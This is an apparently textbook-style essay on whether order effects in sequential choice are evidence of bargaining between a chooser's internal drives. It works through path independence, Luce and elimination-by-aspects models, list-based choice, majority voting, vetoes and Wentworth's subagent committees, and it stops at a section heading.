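# Agenda and Order Effects in Sequential Choice as Evidence of Internal Bargaining

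## What order effects are and why they might show internal bargaining

An order effect is a change in choice caused only by the order in which options are presented. Researchers have looked for order effects in committees, individual people, animals and language models. One explanation is that a single chooser can have several parts with different preferences, and the order of the options affects which part prevails or what bargain the parts reach. A simpler explanation is that the chooser has one set of preferences and the effect comes from noise, learning, limited memory or anchoring, which is the influence of an earlier number or option on a later judgement.

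Suppose a host hands a guest an apple on Monday, offers to swap it for a bag of crisps, and then offers to swap whatever she is holding for a bar of chocolate. She accepts both swaps and ends with the chocolate. On Tuesday the host hands her the crisps, then offers the chocolate, and then offers the apple. She again accepts both swaps and ends with the apple. The snacks and her hunger are the same on both days, and she eats nothing until the offers are over.

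The host's sequence of offers is an agenda, meaning a fixed order in which a chooser compares, accepts or eliminates options or groups of options. If the change of agenda alone changed which snack the guest finally chose, she shows an order effect.

Path dependence is a related idea, but an order effect can occur without it. A chooser is path-dependent when her present choices depend on how she reached her present state, not only on the state itself. On Tuesday the guest gave up chocolate for an apple. Suppose that on Monday, once she held the chocolate, the host had offered her the apple again. If she would have taken it, her choices depend only on what she holds and what is on offer, and the order effect comes from preferences that run in a circle. If she would have refused, her choices are path-dependent, because her response to the same offer, with the same snack in hand, would depend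 on what came before.

### What a fixed utility function rules out

In the classic economic model of choice, a fixed utility function gives each outcome one unchanging score, and the chooser always picks the available outcome with the highest score. As Kopylov (2019) describes it, maximizing a single function accounts for the choices from every menu, meaning any set of available options.

The guest's exchanges do not fit such a function, at least if the only outcomes are the three snacks. If u is her score, Monday's exchanges require u(crisps) > u(apple) and u(chocolate) > u(crisps), while Tuesday's last exchange requires u(apple) > u(chocolate). No three numbers satisfy all three inequalities. Three equal scores would work if she accepts exchanges between snacks she likes equally, but then the order would not have affected anything she cares about.

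The general condition behind the example is path independence, for which Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, gave several sets of axioms, taking up an idea of the economist Kenneth Arrow. Let C(S) stand for whatever the chooser selects from a set S. Path independence requires that, for any two sets A and B,

C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B)).

Under this condition, dividing the options into parts in any way, choosing within each part, and then choosing among the winners gives the same result as choosing from the whole set at once. A fixed utility function without ties always meets the condition, because the option with the highest score overall also has the highest score in its part, so it wins both rounds. The guest's choices do not meet it. On Monday, she in effect chooses between apple and crisps, then between the winner and chocolate. On Tuesday, she in effect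 chooses between crisps and chocolate, then between the winner and the apple. The two agendas give different results, so at least one result must differ from what she would pick from the full tray.

### When order may matter without any puzzle

The contradiction in the guest's scores arose because "apple", "crisps" and "chocolate" stood for complete outcomes. Such labels often leave out details that matter to the chooser, and then order can affect the choices of someone whose utility function never changes.

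Earlier options may carry information about later ones. If the guest opens the crisps and finds them stale, she may reasonably suspect that the chocolate is stale too. Her score for fresh chocolate has not changed, only her estimate of how fresh this chocolate is.

Earlier options may also satiate. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, gives the example of someone who cannot enjoy a film on Sunday because he saw it on Wednesday. People also like different foods at breakfast and at dinner, and Schelling refused to call such values unstable. Someone planning the evening in the morning normally wants to go by the tastes he will have that evening. These wishes compete for time and money but do not conflict. The opposite of satiation is complementarity, where having one thing raises the value of the next, as salted crisps do for a cold drink. In both cases utility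 depends on the whole sequence, so u(crisps, then chocolate) need not equal u(chocolate, then crisps).

The remaining possibility is that how an outcome was reached is part of the outcome. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, describes a government that commits itself to low taxes and then has to reject spending proposals it would have accepted had they come up earlier. Breaking the commitment might damage its credibility, so "more spending" and "more spending after a broken promise" are different outcomes. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, shows that such distinctions can remove path dependence altogether. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. If "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" are treated as separate states, and the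 same is done wherever history makes a difference, the preferences among these finer states no longer depend on the path.

The problem with treating history as part of the outcome is that we can always do it. We can choose a score for "chocolate, after holding an apple and then crisps" to fit whatever the guest did on Monday, and a separate score to fit whatever she did on Tuesday. Unless something restricts which histories may count, the theory fits every sequence of choices, so it predicts nothing. It seems fair to include history only where there is separate evidence that the chooser cares about it, such as her willingness to pay a few pence to receive the same apple by one route rather than the other.

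An order effect is a puzzle for a fixed utility function only after an experimenter has dealt with these possibilities. Describing all the snacks beforehand removes most of the information that the order could convey, and postponing the eating removes satiation and complementarity within the session. Assigning the two agendas at random, across many days or many people, keeps the effect of yesterday's chocolate from being mistaken for an effect of today's order. History is harder to exclude, because the experimenter has to know what the chooser values. Even an order effect that a fixed utility function can't explain may be due to memory or attention rather than bargaining.

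### From one chooser to several drives

The idea that several drives might be involved comes from groups, which can show order effects even when nothing is wrong with any of their members. List's paper uses linked propositions instead of snacks. A decision-maker considers the propositions one at a time and follows its inclination on each, unless the propositions it has already accepted settle the answer, in which case the earlier decisions prevail.

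A court of three judges can reach different verdicts depending on the order in which it decides the issues, even if each judge's views are consistent. Suppose a defendant is liable if and only if there was a contract and he broke it. One judge accepts both premises, another accepts only the contract, and the third accepts only the breach. A majority accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects liability. If the court votes on the premises first, it accepts both and must find the defendant liable. If it votes on liability first, it finds him not liable, and once it has also accepted the contract, it must deny the breach.

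List proves that in this model order makes a difference only if the attitudes that enter the process conflict with one another or leave out something they jointly imply. In one person this is a lapse of rationality, but in a group such as the court it can result solely from combining its members' attitudes. So when one person's choices depend on order, she may be a single, imperfectly rational chooser, or she may be in some respects like the court.

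To spell out the second reading, we can define a drive (or subagent) as any part of a chooser that has its own ranking of outcomes and some influence on the choice. A drive need not be conscious or be a little person. Suppose the guest has three drives. A taste for sweet things ranks chocolate first, then crisps, then the apple. A taste for salt ranks crisps first, then the apple, then chocolate. A concern for health ranks the apple first, then chocolate, then crisps. What she ends up with depends on how the drives are related, and there are four relations to distinguish.

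| Relation between the drives | Monday: apple, crisps, chocolate | Tuesday: crisps, chocolate, apple |
|---|---|---|
| The taste for sweet things dominates | chocolate | chocolate |
| A majority decides each exchange | chocolate | apple |
| Each drive can veto an exchange | apple | crisps |
| The drives bargain | depends on the deal | depends on the deal |

If one drive dominates throughout, the guest behaves as if she had that drive's utility function, and the agenda makes no difference. A guest with several drives can therefore show no order effect. Majority voting produces the observed outcome, because two of the three drives favour each exchange she accepted. Under vetoes, an exchange goes through only if it leaves no drive worse off. The drives disagree about every pair of these snacks, so she would keep whichever snack the host handed her first. That would also be an order effect, but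 it doesn't match what happened, because she did exchange snacks.

Bargaining goes further than any of these, in that drives settle their disagreement by exchange, agreement or threat. One drive accepts a loss in one place because of what it gains or avoids in another. The sweet and the health drives might agree on chocolate on Monday and an apple on Tuesday. The guest's record would then match that of the majority vote, although the order of the offers had nothing to do with it. Swapping the agendas between the days would distinguish the deal from the vote, because the vote would now give the apple on Monday and the chocolate on Tuesday, while the deal would stay the same. Bargaining can also produce a genuine order effect, because the snack in her hand is what all the drives are left with if they fail to agree, and a drive that likes this fallback can hold out for better terms.

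### Where the idea of an inner bargain comes from

The subject draws on three lines of work. The formal tools, including Plott's condition, come from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn many rankings into one decision. The idea of a divided person comes from the economics of self-control. The most recent contribution is from the theory of agents, where Wentworth argues that a consistent but path-dependent system can be modelled as a committee of utility maximizers.

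*Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) traces how Schelling's work moved from negotiations over foreign aid in the 1950s to smokers trying to quit in the 1970s. In the theory he inherited, bargaining is a situation in which two parties both gain from reaching some agreement but differ over which one. Schelling added the study of tactics. For example, a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 wants to pay no more than $16,000. If he can make a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 should he pay more, the seller has to believe that he won't, because the price and the forfeit together would exceed what the house is worth to him. Schelling later saw the same tactic within a single person, whose evening self puts the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom so that his morning self will have to get up.

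In the 1982 lectures, Schelling says only that people act "as if" two selves were alternately in command, and declines to say whether there really are two. Alternating selves would also have trouble negotiating, because they are never present together and so "cannot sit down to talk", in the words of a discussion of his work in Partisan Review (1984). One can bind or outwit the other, but it is less clear how they could strike a deal.

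Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, modelled the person as an organization. A life of T periods contains T "doers", each of which cares only about consumption in its own period, and one "planner", which cares about the satisfaction of all the doers. The doers share one lifetime budget, so more for one means less for the others. Shefrin (2025) describes the version published in 1981 as the first formal economic model with two systems inside one decision-maker. The planner is like an employer and the doers are like its employees. In Thaler's Nobel lecture, printed by Chicago Booth, the planner has two tools, rules that remove the temptation (a host puts the cashew nuts back in the pantry) and guilt, which works like a tax on each bite. The planner therefore manages the doers, which is closer to domination than to a bargain between equals. The psychiatrist George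 Ainslie claims that the parts do bargain. His *Breakdown of Will* (2001) likens individuals to populations of bargaining agents and rejects the picture of a hierarchy of command.

### Two inferences

The argument from order effects to internal bargaining thus has two steps, and either can fail while the other holds.

An order effect does not establish that there are several drives if one set of preferences can account for the behaviour, whether through information, satiation, complementarity and history or through limits on memory or attention, or if the preferences merely changed between offers. Shefrin and Thaler, following the writer Donald McIntosh, insist on the difference between tastes that shift over time and conflict at a single moment, and an order effect alone does not distinguish them. Schelling's hotel guests show what further evidence might look like. One expects to want a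 film in the evening and makes sure that the room has a television. Another expects the same wish but tries to thwart it by asking for a room without a television, and would even pay extra for such a room.

A person can have several drives that don't bargain. One drive might rule, the drives might take turns, or their rankings might combine by something like a vote or a set of vetoes. Wentworth moves rather quickly from several drives to bargaining. The members of his committee need only approve or block a change, yet he offers the result as a theoretical basis for the idea that people contain subagents "constantly negotiating with each other". To establish negotiation, one would have to find a concession on one choice that depends on a return on another, or a threat that changes what a drive accepts. The guest's two days with the snacks include no such concession or threat.

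## Order effects in a single chooser with a fixed utility function

The guest's exchanges contradict a fixed utility function only if she always takes the snack with the higher score. But real choosers' decisions vary from one occasion to the next, and they seldom examine or remember every option. Either of these can make the order of the offers matter, even if the chooser's scores never change and no part of her disagrees with any other.

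### Noisy choice and the Luce rule

The Luce rule, which the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, is a standard model of noisy choice. Every option has a fixed positive value, and the chooser picks each option with a probability proportional to its value. If u(x) is the value of x, then

P(x from A) = u(x) / (the sum of the values of all options in A).

It follows that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is available.

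Suppose the guest values chocolate (x) at 3, crisps (y) at 2 and the apple (z) at 1. If the host offers her all three at once, she picks chocolate with probability 3/6, or 0.50. If he offers them in pairs, she applies the rule to each pair. When she chooses first between chocolate and crisps, and then between her pick and the apple, she has to pick chocolate twice to end up with it, so the probability is 3/5 × 3/4 = 0.45. When she chooses first between crisps and the apple, she has to pick chocolate only once, over whichever of them she kept, so the probability is 2/3 × 3/5 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 0.65.

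| Agenda | Chocolate (x) | Crisps (y) | Apple (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| x meets y, the winner meets z | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| y meets z, the winner meets x | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| x meets z, the winner meets y | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.08 |

When crisps sit out the first round, they even become the likeliest result, although she values chocolate more.

Any snack's chance of winning is exactly 0.20 higher if it sits out the first round than if it plays in it. To see why, suppose the guest settled all three pairwise comparisons in advance, each at random and independently of the others. If one snack beat both of the others, it would win under every agenda. If none did, the comparisons would run in a circle, and the snack that sat out the first round would win. Such circles come from the noise in her comparisons, since her values never run in a circle. A circle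 can run in two directions, each with probability 3/5 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 0.10, so the result depends on the agenda one time in five.

With these values, the guest would end up with chocolate on Monday and the apple on Tuesday about 18 per cent of the time, so two days of snacks can't rule out noise. The order effect would persist even if the host repeated the two agendas for years. The guest would end up with chocolate on about 65 per cent of Mondays and 45 per cent of Tuesdays.

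All this depends on new noise entering at each comparison. Suppose instead that the guest's scores shift with her mood each morning and then stay fixed for the rest of the day. She would then have a fixed ranking on any given day, and the agenda would make no difference. An experimenter could tell these cases apart by offering her all three pairs on the same day, because her choices would sometimes form a cycle if new noise entered each time but never if her scores shifted only in the morning.

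### Top-down and bottom-up agendas

The host's pairs form a bottom-up agenda, in which the chooser picks within groups first and then among the winners. In a top-down agenda, she picks a group first and then an option within it. In *Agendas and Consumer Choice*, Hauser (1986) worked out which noisy rules each kind of agenda can affect. He suggested that people tend to go top-down when they don't know the options well. A tourist might settle on a price range and then a cuisine, while a resident who knows all the restaurants compares her favourite Chinese place with her favourite American one.

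Hauser applied a noisy rule to a top-down agenda by assuming that the chance of picking a group equals the sum of the chances of picking each of its members from the full set. If the guest first decides between the apple and "something from a packet", she chooses the packets with probability 5/6 and then chocolate with probability 3/5. Her overall chance of choosing chocolate is 1/2, the same as without an agenda or with any other grouping.

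By Hauser's invariance theorem, the Luce rule is the only probabilistic rule that no top-down agenda affects. An agenda makes no difference if the chance of picking an option x from the full set always equals the chance of picking x's group times the chance of picking x within that group. Luce derived his rule from this condition, which he took as an axiom.

Bottom-up agendas change choice probabilities even under the Luce rule, as the snack example showed. Crisps and the apple have a combined value of 3, the same as chocolate, and a top-down agenda compares that combined value with chocolate's. A bottom-up agenda first selects either crisps or the apple, so only the selected snack's value, 2 or 1, is compared with chocolate's 3.

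Hauser knew of no probabilistic rule that was immune to bottom-up agendas. Related results suggest that the difficulty is general. Ahn, Echenique and Saito (2018), in *On path independent stochastic choice*, study choices among options that can be averaged, such as lotteries or investment portfolios, when an observer sees only the average choice from each menu. They cite theorems from 1980 and 1981 showing that no continuous rule of this kind satisfies Plott's path independence. The Luce rule satisfies a weaker condition, under which the average choice from two menus combined must lie between the average choices from each, but its exact position may depend on what else was on the menus. These theorems don't settle Hauser's question, because options such as a Honda and a Buick can't be averaged.

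### Elimination by aspects

A well-known objection to the Luce rule is that it ignores similarity between options. In Hauser's example, a buyer is equally likely to choose a Honda Accord or a Buick Skyhawk. If the dealer adds a second, trivially different Accord, the Luce rule gives each car a one-third chance, so the chance that she buys an Accord rises from 50 to 67 per cent for no good reason.

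Elimination by aspects, a model the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, avoids this problem. The chooser values features, or aspects, rather than whole options. She selects one aspect at random, with probability proportional to its value, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option remains. Aspects that all the remaining options share have no influence, because selecting one would eliminate nothing.

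Suppose a shop sells console and portable televisions, each in colour or black and white. A buyer values "console" at 9, "portable" at 1, "colour" at 6 and "black and white" at 4. If she can consider these aspects in any order, she chooses a console nine times in ten and colour six times in ten. She therefore buys the colour console with probability 0.54 and the black-and-white portable with probability 0.04.

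These chances stay the same if the salesman makes her decide first between consoles and portables, or first between colour and black-and-white. But suppose he puts the colour console and the black-and-white portable in one corner, puts the other two sets in another, and asks her to pick a corner. She picks the corner with the colour console with probability 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. The two sets there share no aspects, so she then chooses the black-and-white portable with probability (1 + 4)/20 = 0.25. Its overall chance rises from 0.04 to about 0.15, while the colour console's falls from 0.54 to about 0.44. Hauser proves that this grouping always helps the weakest option and hurts the strongest if the strongest is better on both aspects. In one of his own examples, a similar grouping raises the weakest option's chance from 0.001 to 0.125.

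His compatibility theorem states exactly when a top-down agenda has no effect on elimination by aspects, whatever the values of the aspects. There are two such cases:

- The aspects form a tree, in which branches share nothing. Cars might divide into Japanese and American, and Japanese cars into Hondas and Toyotas. The agenda must be compatible with this tree, meaning that some more finely divided tree contains the divisions of both.
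- The aspects form a factorial structure, in which every combination of features occurs, as with the televisions. The agenda must divide the options by their features, for example all consoles on one side and all portables on the other.

Any other top-down agenda will change the probabilities, except where the values happen to cancel out.

Hauser compared starting a bottom-up agenda with the easy question and with the hard one. For the buyer, console against portable is easy (9 to 1) and colour against black and white is harder (6 to 4). If she starts with the easy question, she first chooses between the two colour sets and between the two black-and-white sets, then chooses between the winners. If she starts with the hard one, she first chooses between the two consoles and between the two portables.

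| Television | All four at once | Easy comparisons first | Hard comparisons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour console | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Black-and-white console | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Colour portable | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Black-and-white portable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Making the easy comparisons first favours the options that were already stronger, while making the hard ones first favours the weaker options. When the hard comparison comes first, one portable always reaches the final. Sometimes the colour portable faces the black-and-white console there. Its colour then counts in its favour, and it wins 35 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent against the colour console. Hauser proves that the direction of the effect is the same for any values, as long as there are two pairs of features and one pair is more lopsided than the other. He advises consumers who want the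 best product to work bottom-up, beginning with the easy comparisons.

Agendas can also make a single chooser act in ways that look irrational. In another of Hauser's examples, one tour company offers Japan with free drinks on the flight, or Japan with a different airline. A second company offers the first trip without the drinks, or a trip to Hong Kong. Nobody choosing among all four trips would take Japan without the drinks. But suppose the traveller has to pick a company first, and weighs each company by the aspects that only it offers. With Hauser's values, Hong Kong counts for 0.05 and free drinks for 0.001, so she picks the second company with probability 0.98. Between that company's two trips she usually prefers Japan, so she ends up in Japan without the drinks with probability 0.93. If the second company drops Hong Kong, that probability falls to zero.

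In Hauser's explanation, someone who has to choose a company in January and a destination in June may gladly give up a few drinks to keep her options open. An observer might take her for a person torn between Japan and Hong Kong.

### What noisy choice means for experiments

Researchers often use factorial designs because these make it easy to separate the effects of different features, but Hauser warns against using them to test agendas. If an experimenter asks buyers to choose between consoles and portables first and finds no effect, she has learned little, since both the Luce rule and elimination by aspects predict none. She should group the televisions across features, as the salesman did with his corners. If that changes people's choices, the Luce rule is wrong, though elimination by aspects may still be right.

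A bottom-up agenda raises the opposite problem, because noise alone predicts an effect. To find evidence of anything beyond noise, an experimenter would have to estimate each person's values from separate choices, calculate how large an effect noise should produce, and check whether the observed effect is larger or runs in the opposite direction. She should do this person by person, because Hauser's theorems concern individual probabilities and a group of Luce choosers with different values does not itself follow the Luce rule. Values fitted to the pooled choices can therefore give the wrong prediction.

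Choices may also fail to show how a person reached them. On a factorial structure, elimination by aspects gives the same probabilities as a strict hierarchy in which the buyer always chooses between consoles and portables first, if she ignores the aspects that both branches share. Hauser suggests looking at response times or asking people to think aloud.

### Choosing from a list

Someone who works through her options one at a time can follow an exact rule, without noise, and still choose differently when the order changes. *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) studies rules that assign a choice to every ordered list instead of every set. In one example, the chooser gives her current favourite a bonus, which amounts to a switching cost. In another, she stops at the first option that is worse than the one before it and takes the earlier one.

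The best-known rule of this kind is satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon described in 1955. A satisficer takes the first option that is good enough, or the last one on the list if none is. The guest's choices fit a satisficer who finds none of the three snacks good enough and so takes the last one, which is chocolate on Monday and the apple on Tuesday.

In a 1981 internal study, American Airlines found that travel agents booked the first flight on their screens 53 percent of the time, and a flight somewhere on the first screen almost 92 percent of the time. This pattern is what one would expect from satisficers, but it doesn't prove that the agents were satisficing. If they believed that the system listed better flights first, a flight's position was evidence of its quality, and even a perfect maximizer would have had reason to book from the top.

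A satisficer's choices can depend on the order of a list even though dividing the list makes no difference. Rubinstein and Salant adapt Plott's path independence condition to lists by keeping the winners of the parts in their original order. They prove that a rule meets this condition exactly when the chooser maximizes a fixed ranking that may contain ties, and breaks each tie by taking either the first or the last of the tied options. A satisficer behaves as if all the good-enough options tied, with the first one winning, and all the others tied below them, with the last one winning. An experimenter who only divided lists would therefore miss the order effect.

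An exact rule can also produce choices that look random. If a shopper always follows the same rule but each website lists the cameras in a different order, an observer who doesn't see the order will think she chooses at random.

Limited attention can make an option more popular when the list gets longer. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students to imagine editing a law journal with room for one more paper, seven candidates and time to read only three. The papers were numbered arbitrarily, but 79 percent of the students said they would read paper 1 and only 14 percent said they would read paper 5. About 39 percent picked the first three papers, and 19 percent picked the first, the middle and the last. An editor who would rank paper 5 highest would therefore usually miss it. In a list of nine, paper 5 would be in the middle, so she might be more likely to read and publish it. A Luce chooser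 could never behave like this, because adding options always lowers the chance that each existing one is chosen. The survey was hypothetical, though, and Rubinstein and Salant only conjecture that the pattern extends to longer lists.

Ishii, Kovach and Ulku (2020), in *A Model of Stochastic Choice From Lists*, model a chooser who looks down a list to a random depth and then makes a noisy choice among the options she has seen. Suppose the guest is equally likely to look at the first one, two or three snacks, and then applies the Luce rule with values of 3 for chocolate, 2 for crisps and 1 for the apple. If the list runs chocolate, crisps, apple, she picks chocolate with probability 0.70. If the order is reversed, the probability is 0.17.

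### Limited memory and simple rules

Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, asks how much a chooser has to remember. He models the chooser as an automaton, a machine that reads a list one option at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states, and its state is its only record of the options it has already read. The state and the current option determine whether the machine stops and, if not, which state it enters next. When it stops or the list ends, it outputs a choice. Salant measures the complexity of a rule by the smallest number of states a machine needs to carry it out.

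Satisficing requires a single state, which stands for "nothing good enough so far", and Salant proves that every one-state rule is a form of satisficing. Always choosing the best of n possible options requires n − 1 states. The machine needs one state for each option that could be the best so far, except the best of all, because it can stop as soon as it reads that one. With a hundred possible flights, a maximizer needs 99 states.

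His main theorem on order effects shows that a rule needs at least n − 1 states if it makes the same choice from the list (a, b) as from (b, a) for every pair of options. The theorem also shows that a rule needs more than n − 1 states if it makes the same choice from every reordering of every list but doesn't maximize a fixed ranking. For example, someone who always takes the second-best slice of cake out of politeness has to remember both the best and the second-best so far. Any rule with fewer states than maximization therefore shows an order effect for at least one pair of options. A rule with exactly n − 1 states that isn't maximization also depends on order, though perhaps only in longer lists.

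The proof of the first part is simple. A machine that ignores order in pairs can stop immediately for at most one option. If it stopped immediately for both a and b, it would choose a from (a, b) and b from (b, a). After reading any other option, it has to continue, and it needs a different state for each. Suppose it entered the same state after a as after b, and the rule chooses a from that pair. If b came next and the list ended there, the machine would have to output a, in case a had come first. But then it would also output a from (b, b), which doesn't contain a. So every option except at most one needs its own state, and the machine needs at least n − 1 states.

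Complicated rules can also depend on order, so the theorem doesn't show that anyone whose choices depend on order is using a simple rule. It also guarantees only one such pair, which may not be a pair that an experimenter tests. And the number of states measures only one kind of mental effort. Salant notes that it leaves out the effort of finding the next option and of understanding which options are available.

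Salant also derives the best rule for a chooser limited to K states, assuming that each new option comes from the same distribution and that the list has a fixed chance of ending after each one. The rule is a more elaborate kind of satisficing. The chooser remembers an option only if it is one of K − 1 particular options, and each time she finds a better one of these, she raises her standard for accepting anything else.

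Suppose a woman looking for a flat will at first accept any that scores above 7. If she sees a certain flat that scores 6, she keeps it in reserve and holds out for more than 8. If she sees flats scoring 7.5, 6 and 5, in that order, she takes the first. If she sees them in the order 6, 7.5, 5, she passes over the 7.5 and ends up with the 6. She would have taken the 7.5 if the list had ended there, so the extra flat at the end leaves her worse off.

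The chooser gives each flat a fixed score, but her response to it depends on what she saw before. She is a single chooser using her limited memory well, though an observer might suspect that one of her drives is holding out for better terms.

Experiments can test whether an order effect comes from the effort of remembering. In *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, Banovetz and Oprea (2023) had a computer track and organize past events for their subjects, who then abandoned simpler rules and used the most complex ones, which were optimal. A similar aid should shrink an order effect caused by the effort of remembering, but there is no reason to expect it to shrink one caused by new noise in each comparison.

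## What voting, vetoes and contracts between drives would predict

If the guest's order effect persists when she has a memory aid and is larger than noise would produce, disagreement between her drives becomes a more plausible cause. Such disagreement could produce several kinds of order effect, and the kind an experimenter should expect depends on how the drives reach a decision.

### Majority voting

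The guest's taste for sweet things ranks chocolate (A) first, crisps (B) second and the apple (C) third. Her taste for salt ranks them B-C-A, and her concern for health ranks them C-A-B. Two of the three drives prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preference is circular even though each drive's ranking is consistent. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

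Three options allow three pairwise agendas, which differ only in which option is left out of the first vote. If the drives vote sincerely, each supporting the option it prefers in each pair, the option introduced last wins under every agenda. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it is between A and C, C wins and then loses to B.

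Drives that know the agenda and think ahead will vote differently. No drive gains by voting insincerely in the last round, so the drives can work out where each first-round result would lead. Suppose A meets B, and the winner then meets C. C would beat A but lose to B, so the first vote is in effect a choice between C and B, and B wins it with the support of the sweet and salt drives. The sweet drive votes against chocolate, its favourite, because chocolate would then lose to the apple, the option the sweet drive likes least.

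| Agenda | Result of sincere voting | What the first vote decides in effect | Result with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meets B, the winner meets C | C | C or B | B |
| B meets C, the winner meets A | A | A or C | C |
| A meets C, the winner meets B | B | A or B | A |

With foresight, the winner is always the option that would have lost the first head-to-head comparison under sincere voting.

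Sincere voting fits what the guest did, since she ended each day with the last food offered, chocolate on Monday and the apple on Tuesday. With foresighted voting she would have refused every exchange, ending Monday with the apple and Tuesday with the crisps. She would have done the same if each drive had a veto. To tell these two rules apart, the host could start Monday with the crisps and then offer the apple, with chocolate still to come. She would keep the crisps under vetoes, but under foresighted voting she would take the apple, even though only her concern for health prefers it to crisps, and then refuse the chocolate.

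Majority voting produces an order effect only if there is a cycle. If three drives each ranked three options at random, a cycle would occur in 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 5.6 per cent. In all the others, one option beats both of its rivals and wins under every agenda, whether or not the drives vote with foresight. Cycles are impossible if the options lie along a single scale and each drive likes an option less the further it is from that drive's favourite point. Drives that disagreed only about the size of the portion would therefore show no order effect. Cycles are much harder to avoid when the options differ along several dimensions. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if no such option beats all the others, a suitable series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other.

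If the guest's drives vote sincerely, she takes chocolate over crisps, crisps over the apple and the apple over chocolate every time the host offers her those pairs. Noise can also produce this cycle, but not reliably, because no set of values in the Luce rule gives all three choices a probability above one half. With the values used earlier, she would take the apple over chocolate only 25 per cent of the time.

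Such a guest can be exploited if her drives vote on each offer without foreseeing the next. Holding chocolate, she would pay a penny to exchange it for the apple, another to exchange the apple for crisps, and a third to get the chocolate back. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defines a money-pump argument as one in which the agent pays for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what decisions it would face. This simple scheme doesn't work on the guest if her drives foresee all three offers. She would pay one penny for the apple, which a majority of her drives prefer to chocolate, and refuse the other two exchanges.

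### Vetoes

With only two drives, a majority requires both, so either drive can block a change. Wentworth's committee in *Why Subagents?* has this rule. One member prefers pizza with pepperoni, regardless of mushrooms, and the other prefers pizza with mushrooms, regardless of pepperoni. Both will approve a swap from plain cheese to either topping, and from either topping to a pizza with both, but they will never agree to swap pepperoni and mushroom in either direction.

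If a waiter brings this committee a plain cheese pizza and then offers pepperoni followed by mushroom, it ends up with pepperoni. If he reverses the offers, it ends up with mushroom. The first acceptable option wins, whereas sincere voting in a cycle favours the last. If the waiter also offers a pizza with both toppings, the committee ends up with that one whatever the order. Vetoes therefore produce order effects only among options that the members disagree about.

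The committee can't be led through a series of changes back to where it started, because some member would have to approve a change for the worse. The guest's exchanges did end where they started, so they aren't evidence of vetoes.

The committee has incomplete preferences, meaning that it neither ranks pepperoni and mushroom nor treats them as equally good. An indifferent chooser would be willing to swap either topping for the other, and would certainly swap if the waiter added a penny. The committee would refuse to swap even with the penny, unless the penny were enough to compensate the member who loses a topping. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact rationality conditions under which tests of this kind reveal incomplete preferences. A refusal alone doesn't reveal them, because a chooser with one ranking and a switching cost might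 also refuse.

The committee's choices don't fit a hidden ranking that puts one of the two toppings above the other. Wentworth describes how to construct such a ranking by sorting the pizzas so that each comes after any the committee is known to like less, then using each pizza's position as its score. Cheese might get 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3, but pepperoni and mushroom could equally swap scores. If mushroom scores higher, the committee should give up pepperoni for it, which it never does, and swapping the scores wrongly predicts the opposite trade.

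### Order dimension and hidden state

Wentworth also argues the converse, that a committee requiring unanimous agreement can represent any consistent preferences among a finite number of outcomes. By consistent, he means that the preferences contain no cycles. He places the outcomes in a space with one dimension for each committee member. The system prefers Y to X exactly when Y is no lower than X on any dimension and higher on at least one. For the pizzas, one dimension records pepperoni and the other mushrooms. Cheese is at (0, 0), pepperoni at (1, 0), mushroom at (0, 1) and both toppings at (1, 1).

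The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of dimensions that can represent them, which is two for the pizzas. It gives the size of the smallest committee that would behave this way, but the real number of drives may differ. If each of the guest's three drives could veto every exchange, she would never give up one snack for another. Two drives with exactly opposite rankings would produce the same behaviour, so its order dimension is two even though she has three drives. A person with no drives in this sense, who simply hates changing her mind, would also be represented by a committee of two. The representation describes choices, and its existence doesn't show that anything inside the chooser corresponds to the committee's members.

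Wentworth extends the argument to path dependence by adding hidden state, which consists of internal variables that the system's own choices change. His main example is a financial market, where earlier events determine which traders have become rich, so the market as a whole may hold different assets even if prices end up the same. He argues that a market therefore has no utility function in general, although nobody can exploit it.

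Treating states with different histories as separate removes path dependence but leaves gaps in the preferences, which a committee with vetoes can represent. For the traveller who prefers New York or Boston depending on where she has come from, "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" become separate states, though they look the same from outside. She can't move directly from one to the other, so she has no preference between them. Similarly, a market has no preference between two distributions of wealth, because its traders never spontaneously redistribute their money.

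Unlike the pizza committee's members, the market's traders who gain from a trade can compensate those who would otherwise object. Several internal redistributions may be compatible with the same external trade, and the market will accept the trade if at least one of them leaves no trader worse off. Such compensation is bargaining in the strict sense, because one trader's consent depends on what another gives in return.

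Evolution and competition tend to eliminate creatures that waste resources, but Wentworth sees no reason why they should eliminate path dependence as such. Human behaviour looks highly path-dependent to him, so he suggests that it approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximizers. If a future AI calculated a person's preferences from a complete scan of her brain, he would bet on it finding something closer to several negotiating optimizers than to a single one.

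He cites no experiments on human path dependence, and the argument covers only path dependence without cycles. The committee's members also cannot negotiate. They can only say yes or no to the next pizza, so they will sometimes keep one that both would gladly have given up. If they could negotiate, they might do better, and their choices would then look different.

### Contracts that complete the preferences

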